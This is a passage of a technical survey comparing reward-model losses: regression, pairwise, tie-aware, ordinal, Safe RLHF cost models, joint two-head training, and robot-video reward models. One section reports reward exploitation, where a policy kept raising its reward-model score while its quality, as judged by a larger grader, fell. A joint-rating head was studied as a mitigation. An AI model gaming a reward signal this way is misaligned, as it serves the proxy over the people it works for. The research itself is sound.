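Small changes in the data affected the score as much as the choice of loss did. After submitting the paper, the team learned that 42 of its prompts shared a seven-word phrase with a RewardBench prompt. Removing them lowered the best recipe's score from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger difference than the one between regression and scaled pairwise training.

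The source of the benchmark's labels had an even larger effect. The final model trailed the best *Skywork-Reward* model by 5.7 points on Chat Hard. It was within 2.2 points on the subsets where people had chosen the right answer, but 11 to 19 points behind on those where GPT-4 had chosen it. The Skywork training data included judgements by GPT-4, which may explain the difference.

A later replication gave mixed results on which use of preference strength is better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. Scaling beat the margin in five of the six combinations of model and dataset on RewardBench, but in only two of six on the harder RM-Bench. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the closest match to the original experiment, the margin scored higher on both benchmarks,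 with 80.2 against 75.7 on RewardBench. However, they trained for eight passes over the data, and Wang and colleagues had seen overfitting after one, so the results may partly reflect how sensitive each loss is to overtraining.

The results show that pairwise and regression training can reach similar accuracy on good data. The scores are too close to rank the two approaches, and whether scaling works better than a margin depends on the base model and the benchmark.

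### A fixed scale and a floating one

The two kinds of model differ most clearly in their scores. The regression model's predictions mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning they had for annotators: 4 is perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. An engineer filtering training data can keep every response that scores above 3, whatever the prompt.

The final pairwise model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. This model had started from the regression model, so one pass of pairwise training was enough to lose the original scale. Its scores are only useful for comparing responses to the same prompt, so an engineer can't filter data with a fixed threshold.

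Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated, by which they mean that the scores stay in the range of the ratings. They didn't check whether responses with a predicted score of 3 have an average rating of 3. Squared error favours that match but doesn't guarantee it.

The order of the two stages also matters. Regression after pairwise training gave 92.2, less than regression alone. If pairwise training gives a response a score of −15 and its rating is 2, the squared error is 289 and its slope is −34, whereas the slope of the scaled loss never exceeds 3 in magnitude. The first regression steps would therefore be very large, and Wang and colleagues suspect that starting from the pairwise-trained model is no better than starting from a random scalar head.

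The paper uses the pairwise model for reinforcement learning. The method samples four responses per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three, so the reward's arbitrary zero point cancels. Training raised the language model's score from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test in which GPT-4 judges responses to difficult user requests. Regression also works for reinforcement learning, but the paper recommends it mainly for filtering data.

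### Models with room for ties

HelpSteer2's annotators couldn't declare ties, and the team dropped pairs whose labels cancelled out. Both choices affect how large a score gap a pairwise model learns. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) use Rao and Kupper's 1967 model to analyse the effect of not allowing ties. The model extends Bradley–Terry with a threshold a ≥ 0. If d is the first response's score minus the second's, the first wins with probability σ(d − a), the second wins with probability σ(−d − a), and they tie otherwise.

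If a is 1 and the true gap is 2, the better response wins 73% of the time, loses 5% and ties 22%. If annotators have to choose and settle ties at random, the better response wins 84% of the time, and the plain pairwise loss learns a gap of 1.67 instead of 2. Splitting each tied label half and half, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives the same result. If the team drops the ties instead, the better response wins 94% of the remaining comparisons and the learned gap rises to 2.74. The responses are ranked correctly in both cases, so the error matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N.

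The distortion from dropping ties depends on the model, however. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares Rao and Kupper's model with Davidson's 1970 model. In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is always e^d, so dropping ties causes no distortion. There is little data to show which model fits human annotators better. Liu, Ge and Zhu had language models label the ties for their experiments because so few human datasets include any.

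### Graded labels as probabilities

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, handle ties and degrees of preference with one formula. They turn each label into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and minimise

−Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d)

This loss is cross-entropy with a fractional label. Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − Z, so training with a label of 0.75 widens the gap until σ(d) reaches 0.75, at d = 1.10, and narrows any larger gap. The plain, margin and scaled losses would keep widening the gap past that point.

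The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If so, graded labels give the same average loss as yes-or-no labels, but with less noise. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, labels of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.16. With 0.5 as a third option, annotators could choose 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. If 0.8 is itself an option and everyone chooses it, the variance is zero. The slope of the loss varies with the label, so less noisy labels make training steps less erratic.

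Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated labels from a large reward model. A 1-billion-parameter reward model reached 76.7% on RewardBench with two levels, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 82.4%, 85.8%, 85.8% and 87.0%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were well under one percentage point. Replacing ordinary pairs with ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench. With a quarter of the data tied, the smaller model's accuracy stayed at about 77%, and the larger model's rose from 83.2% to 84.9%. With half tied, both did slightly worse than with no ties.

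The simulated labels satisfied the key assumption by design, but human labels may not. For example, everyone might agree that one response is slightly better because its formatting is a little clearer. The right value of Z would then be 1, although every annotator chose "slightly better". The researchers propose changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. HelpSteer2's annotators had no such instruction. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this loss by assigning fixed probabilities to human strength labels. On RewardBench, it came last, behind the margin and scaled losses, in four of six combinations and first in the other two.

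### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues let the data determine what the labels mean. In their model, an annotator perceives the gap between two responses with a random error and chooses a label according to the range in which the result falls. The boundaries between the ranges are thresholds, which the model learns together with the scores. The probability of a label with lower threshold a and upper threshold b is

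σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

and the loss is its negative logarithm. With only one threshold on each side of zero, this is Rao and Kupper's model.

If the thresholds are ±1, ±2 and ±3 and the gap is 0.8, the model predicts a tie with probability 41%, "slightly better" with 22%, "better" with 13% and "much better" with 10%. The remaining 14% goes to labels favouring the other response. If the label is "much better", the loss is 2.305, the same as the margin loss in the earlier example. In general, the margin loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a label at least as strong as the one given. It is consistent with Afsharrad and colleagues' own model with thresholds fixed by hand, although they criticise it for having no underlying model of how people choose labels.

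The two losses differ for weaker labels. If annotators call a response slightly better and the gap is 5, the margin loss is only 0.02. The threshold loss is 3.5 because the gap is too large for a "slightly better" label. Training with the threshold loss therefore narrows the gap.

The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in three of six combinations on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. It also predicted preference strength better. Its label was within one level of the annotators' label for 72.5% of held-out pairs, compared with at most 48.7% for models trained with other losses, to which the researchers fitted thresholds after training.

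They also report that when this model misorders a pair, the two scores differ by 0.5 on average, against 3.8 for the plain pairwise loss. This comparison is weaker because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. The method also needs a penalty on large thresholds, which keeps the gaps small. Without it, a model that fits all the labels could keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores and thresholds together.

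### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), from February 2026, combines a rating scale with pairwise training. The model has no scalar head. It reads a response and assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9, using the scores its unembedding matrix gives to those nine digits. The probability that the preferred response wins is the chance that its rating is higher when both ratings are drawn independently:

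P(w beats l) = Σ_s p_w(s) · Σ_{t < s} p_l(t)

The loss is −log P. Suppose the winner has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the loser has equal chances of a 5 and a 3. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so P is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. The score used as a reward is the average rating, here 6.2 for the winner and 4.0 for the loser.

The scale has fixed ends, but comparisons alone don't determine what each rating means, because moving all four ratings in the example up by one gives the same loss. The researchers therefore label some of the responses good, normal or bad, and train the model to rate good ones 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. If the loss depended only on whether a rating fell in the right range, raising a good response from 7 to 9 would not reduce it. They avoid this by enlarging the set of rating pairs that count as correct,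 a method they call region flooding. Training can mix these labelled responses with ordinary preference pairs.

With the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower with the Bradley–Terry loss than with the new one. The quality labels reduced the expected calibration error on RewardBench, measured over the three quality levels, from 10.6% to 5.2%. However, the model's RewardBench accuracy in the main comparison fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, which the researchers attribute to noise in labels that came largely from an AI system.

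A smaller test on role-playing conversations used more careful labels and included a margin loss. For models trained on a mixture of role-playing and general data, the average over four measures was 66.3 with Bradley–Terry, 67.9 with a margin, 68.1 with the rating distribution and 70.2 with quality labels added. The distribution by itself was hardly better than a margin, and most of the gain over the margin loss came from the quality labels, which record whether a response is good, information that a comparison can't supply.

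### Nvidia's later reward models

Nvidia used the scaled loss again to train models on its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has more than 40,000 pairs, including programming, science and 13 languages besides English. The team no longer considered RewardBench relevant for top models, since the best scored above 95% and some of its pairs contained clues to the correct answer, such as different formats for correct and incorrect mathematics answers. On RM-Bench, 70-billion-parameter models trained with the scaled loss on different parts of the dataset scored between 73.5% and 82.4%, a much wider spread than between losses in the HelpSteer2 experiment.

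The most accurate of these models, trained on the multilingual part, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, against 79.9% for one trained on the English parts. But reinforcement learning with the English model raised a language model's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while using the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8.

The team also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The best reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, or 85.5% when it averaged its scores over 32 critiques. A single judgement took more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, which the team considered impractical for reinforcement learning. Later in 2025, *RLBFF* moved towards yes-or-no labels, with reward models that judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle.

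By the end of the year, Nvidia was using generative models for reinforcement learning despite the extra computation they need. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one with 235 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on HelpSteer3 and other data. The paper cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for a language model to exploit. The first *Nemotron-Cascade* still used the plain pairwise loss that December, but its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses the generative model. That model reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two. HelpSteer2's annotators made the same two kinds of judgement.

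## Safe RLHF and later systems: ranking and classification terms in one loss

A pairwise loss and a pointwise loss can also train one model at the same time. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, uses both to train a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. A higher cost means a more harmful response. A separate, ordinary reward model scores helpfulness.

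Annotators labelled each response as safe or harmful, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They also ranked responses to the same prompt by how harmful they were, so two responses with the same label could still be ranked against each other.

### Two terms on one score

Write C for the cost, w for the more harmful response in a pair and l for the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The loss for the pair is

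−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l)

The first term is the pairwise logistic loss, and the other two are pointwise logistic losses. The notation is easy to misread because the "winner" w is the worse response. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that complies is w, with s = +1, and the refusal is l, with s = −1.

Suppose two responses are both harmful, and the cost model gives −1 to the worse one and −2 to the other. The order is right, so the pairwise term is 0.31. But both costs are negative, which classifies the responses as harmless, so the pointwise terms are 1.31 and 2.13. Adding 4 to both costs leaves the pairwise term at 0.31 and cuts the pointwise terms to 0.05 and 0.13.

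For the less harmful response, the pairwise term pushes the cost down with a slope of magnitude 0.27, while the pointwise term pushes it up with a slope of magnitude 0.88. For the worse response, both terms push the cost up, with a combined magnitude of 1.00. Both costs therefore rise, but the worse response's cost rises faster, so the gap between them widens.

Dai and colleagues also interpret the pointwise terms as comparisons. They imagine a response y₀ exactly on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response y is more harmful than y₀ with probability σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). A safety label is then the result of a comparison with y₀, which nobody has to write. Rho and Lee fixed the score of a rejection at zero for the same reason.

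### A limit on average cost

Dai and colleagues wanted to make a language model as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. Pairwise training alone leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so a limit on them would have no fixed meaning.

The training objective is the average reward minus λ times the average cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. During training, λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, and falls when the average cost is below it.

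The cost model's zero point matters because it determines when training should stop increasing λ, the weight on harm. If the average cost is −2 and the limit is 0, λ should fall. If the cost model added 5 to every score, the average would appear to be 3, and λ would keep rising even though the responses were already safe enough. With a fixed λ, the added 5 would make no difference, because it would lower the objective equally for every response.

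The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't guarantee that every response is safe. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3, which satisfies the stricter limit.

Later work kept the same threshold. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe if and only if its cost is at most zero, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also sets the threshold for harm at zero.

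### Accuracy on both tasks

The cost model separated safe responses from harmful ones more accurately than it ranked pairs. The "unified" models in the table were trained and tested on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
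| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 74.0% |

Ranking is probably harder for people too, since annotators agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time. Classification accuracy dropped after the first round, at the same time as researchers added prompts they had written to provoke harmful responses.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The annotators also rated the final model as more helpful. This result reflects the whole procedure, including new prompts and labels in each round, so it is only weak evidence about the loss.

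Dai and colleagues got more direct evidence by replacing the cost with the logit of a safety classifier trained without the rankings. The language model's harmlessness improved much less. A likely reason is that safe-or-harmful labels don't distinguish mild harm from severe harm. The classifier's logit reflects how likely a response is to count as harmful, while rankings also show which of two clearly harmful responses is worse.

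Safe RLHF also tested reinforcement learning with a fixed weight on the cost, which doesn't require the cost to have a meaningful zero, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable λ. This supports having a meaningful zero. However, Safe RLHF did not retrain the cost model on rankings alone, so the results don't show whether the pointwise terms help or hurt the ranking of responses.

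*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for dropping the pairwise term. When two responses are both harmless, that term still trains the model to assign one of them a higher cost. In one of the paper's examples, the Safe RLHF model gives a safe response a score of 0.80 and classifies it as unsafe, while a model trained with a classification loss gives it 0.05.

Harmless responses do get different costs, but costs of −5 and −3 satisfy both terms. If a harmless pair is in the right order, the pairwise term pushes the higher cost up with a gradient of magnitude below 0.5. Once that cost reaches zero, the pointwise term pushes it back down with a gradient of magnitude at least 0.5. The pairwise term alone therefore doesn't explain why a harmless response would end up above zero. The two cost models also differ in training data and architecture, which could account for the example.

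### Two heads on one representation

Both kinds of loss can also shape a model without acting on the same score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two heads on one language model. One head produces a preference score, and the other predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. If h is the hidden representation, the loss is

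−log σ(w · (h_better − h_worse)) + ‖V h − t‖²

where w holds the weights of the preference head, V has one row of weights for each attribute, and t is the list of ratings that the response received from people or from another language model. The last term adds up the squared errors over all attributes. HelpSteer2's developers had trained on ratings first and preferences afterwards, whereas here both losses adjust the shared network throughout training. The preference pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets.

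Zhang and colleagues support this design with a bound that links squared error to errors in predicted preferences. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. If the gap between two scores is wrong by some amount, the predicted preference probability is therefore wrong by at most a quarter of that amount. If MSE is the mean squared error of the individual scores, this gives

average error in preference probability ≤ ¼ · √(2 · MSE)

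For example, a mean squared error of 0.25 limits the average error in probability to 0.18. An error that small can't reverse a pair in which the better response wins 70% of the time, but it can reverse a pair at 55%. The constant 2 under the root is valid only if the errors on the two responses don't tend to have opposite signs. In the worst case the constant is 4, which raises the limit in the example to 0.25. The converse fails, as it did for the pointwise and pairwise logistic losses.

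The bound concerns a single score, but the squared error in the joint loss applies to a different head. Zhang and colleagues connect the two heads using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Ratings add information about the parameters that both heads share, so estimates of those parameters vary less from one sample to another. They conclude that both heads become more accurate. Their proof assumes that ratings and preferences are positively correlated, the estimates are essentially unbiased, and the dataset is large. Real networks may not meet these conditions.

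### Results with the shared representation

The table compares average RewardBench scores for joint training and for training each head alone on its own data. The runs used either 400,000 preference pairs with about 240,000 responses rated by GPT models, or 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses.

| Base model and number of pairs | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint | Rating head alone | Rating head, joint |
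|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped in every comparison, but the joint model also saw more labels than either baseline. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model removed most of this advantage in labels. Its preference pairs came from adding up each response's ratings, so they contained no new human judgements. Joint training still raised the rating head's score from 51.3 to 56.8 on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 on the GPT-rated data.

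These gains suggest that the pairwise loss helps even without new labels. But both baselines scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it is unclear whether a well-trained rating model would benefit as much. On HelpSteer2, accuracy rose by 19 points in RewardBench's Reasoning category and fell by 5 in Chat.

The paper claims that a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed one with 70 billion parameters, by 89.0 to 88.8. Both were trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, but the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs, which were used again to learn how much weight to give each attribute. The 70-billion-parameter regression models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored higher than both, at 92.4 and 93.0.

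Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the extra head makes a reward model harder to exploit. They trained language models against each reward model and graded the results with a larger preference model. With the ordinary pairwise reward model based on Gemma 2B, the grade rose and then fell, while the reward that the language model was maximising kept rising. With the joint model, both kept rising. GPT-4o preferred the answers of language models trained against the joint model in 75.7% of comparisons with 40,000 pairs and 71.3% with 400,000.

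The researchers attribute this to the ratings, which cover several qualities at once. Training against the ordinary reward model raised the joint model's rating-head scores only for complexity and verbosity, and lowered them for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Because these scores come from the joint model itself, the GPT-4o comparison is better evidence of an improvement.

### Robot videos

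*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines three objectives to train a model that scores how well a robot in a video carries out an instruction, such as "fold the towel". The video takes the place of the response, but the question of which loss to use is the same. The model is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes text and images, and is trained on more than a million videos and other recorded attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot.

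The progress objective trains the model to predict how much of the task is complete at each frame. In a successful demonstration, the label rises evenly from 0 to 1, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The model assigns a probability to each of ten ranges of progress and is trained with cross-entropy. The success objective is a yes-or-no classification of each frame, and the preference objective trains the model to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction.

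Preferences are useful here because failed attempts rarely have progress labels. A robot may lift a cup, drop it and lift it again, and marking its progress at every frame would be a lot of work. But a failed attempt can be ranked below a successful one, which is enough to form a preference pair. Liang and colleagues also paired videos of different tasks, and successful videos with partly reversed copies, so they needed no new human comparisons.

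The model's progress scores were tested on six datasets that came from three institutions and were not in its training data. The first measure is the correlation between each frame's score and its position in a successful video, which is 1 if the scores rise in a straight line. The second is Kendall's τ, which compares the final scores of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column gives the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts.

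| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.806 | 0.292 | 0.075 |
| With preferences, no failed attempts | 0.939 | 0.507 | 0.237 |
| Full model | 0.945 | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| Bradley–Terry in place of joint comparison | 0.862 | 0.325 | 0.242 |

Trained on progress labels alone, the model learned to recognise a task moving forward but not to rank attempts by quality. The low correlation in the first row comes mostly from one robot's dataset, where it was 0.20, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 on the other five.

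The last row concerns the choice of preference loss. In the Bradley–Terry version, the model scores each video separately, and the loss depends on the difference between the two scores. In the full model, it reads both videos in one sequence and produces a single logit z for the first being better. Liang and colleagues report that switching from the Bradley–Terry version to the full model raised the correlation from 0.862 to 0.948 and Kendall's τ from 0.325 to 0.655. Their table gives slightly lower figures for the full model, 0.945 and 0.643. Without ties, a rise in τ from 0.325 to 0.655 would mean the share of misordered pairs fell from 34% to 17%.

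This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Both versions use cross-entropy on the probability that the first video is better. The Bradley–Terry version computes each score from one video and sets z to r₁ − r₂, while the full model can compare the two videos in detail before it produces z. Liang and colleagues credit the improvement to attention across both videos. A better test of the loss would use a model that reads both videos, produces a score for each, and is trained on the difference between the scores.

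When a model reads both items together, comparing every pair among 100 videos takes 4,950 judgements, whereas scoring each video separately takes 100. The pairwise judgements can also form cycles. The full model avoids both problems at test time because its progress head needs only one video, and the preference objective can still improve the shared representation during training.

The success head provides an absolute threshold. In one experiment, a robot practised moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table, and each attempt ended once the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.6. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% when it practised with another reward model. Removing the success objective from training lowered Kendall's τ from 0.64 to 0.60, so the success labels seem to improve the progress scores slightly.

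### Weights and contradictory labels

Each pair contributes one ranking label and two safety labels, and Dai and colleagues added the three corresponding loss terms without weighting them. This is a natural choice because each term is the negative logarithm of a probability, so if the labels are independent given the costs, the sum is the negative log-likelihood of all three.

A pairwise loss and a squared error have no such common unit. Rescaling ratings from 0–4 to 0–1 divides the squared errors by 16 if the predictions shrink in proportion, so the same weight gives the rating loss less influence. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the rating loss. At 0.01, the rating head did slightly worse than a model trained on ratings alone, and at 10, the preference head did slightly worse than a model trained on preferences alone. At 0.1 and 1, both heads beat these baselines.

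Liang and colleagues compared equal weights for the progress and preference terms with doubling the weight of one or the other. Equal weights gave the best results, with a Kendall's τ of 0.919 on simulated tasks, against 0.898 with double weight on preferences and 0.875 with double weight on progress. Adding an objective can still worsen results on another. In a simulated experiment without failed attempts, adding preferences raised τ from 0.63 to 0.74 but lowered the correlation with time from 0.96 to 0.90.

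Labels can also contradict each other. Suppose an annotator marks response A as harmless and response B as harmful, but ranks A as the more harmful of the two. The safety labels push B's cost above A's, while the ranking pushes A's cost above B's. The Safe RLHF loss for this pair is lowest when both costs are exactly 0, so the three labels cancel out and give the model no information about either response.

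Honest disagreement can have a similar effect. Suppose half of the annotators have a strict standard and call both responses harmful, and half have a lenient one and call neither harmful, but 90% of all annotators agree that A is worse than B. The pointwise terms alone would put both costs at 0, while the pairwise term alone would put them 2.2 apart. Minimizing the combined loss gives costs of about 0.58 for A and −0.58 for B. These costs imply that 64% of annotators consider A harmful, when 50% do, and that 76% consider A worse than B, when 90% do.

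The conflict is much smaller when the costs are far from zero. If 99% of annotators call each response harmful and 90% consider A worse, the best costs are about 6.1 for A and 4.0 for the other response. These give predicted probabilities of harm of 99.8% and 98.2%, so the model can fit the ranking almost perfectly with only a small error in each safety prediction.

Dai and colleagues reduced one source of contradictions by asking annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when annotators had to combine both in a single preference.

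Liang and colleagues instead left out labels that were likely to conflict. People often keep recording after a robot has finished, so a frame that shows a completed task could get a progress label of only 0.9. The team watched ten videos from each source to estimate when the tasks were finished, and corrected the labels. They excluded frames just before completion from the success loss, and most failed attempts from the progress loss. Where the end points varied too much to correct, as in a collection of about 108,000 recordings of a two-armed mobile robot, they used the videos only for preferences.
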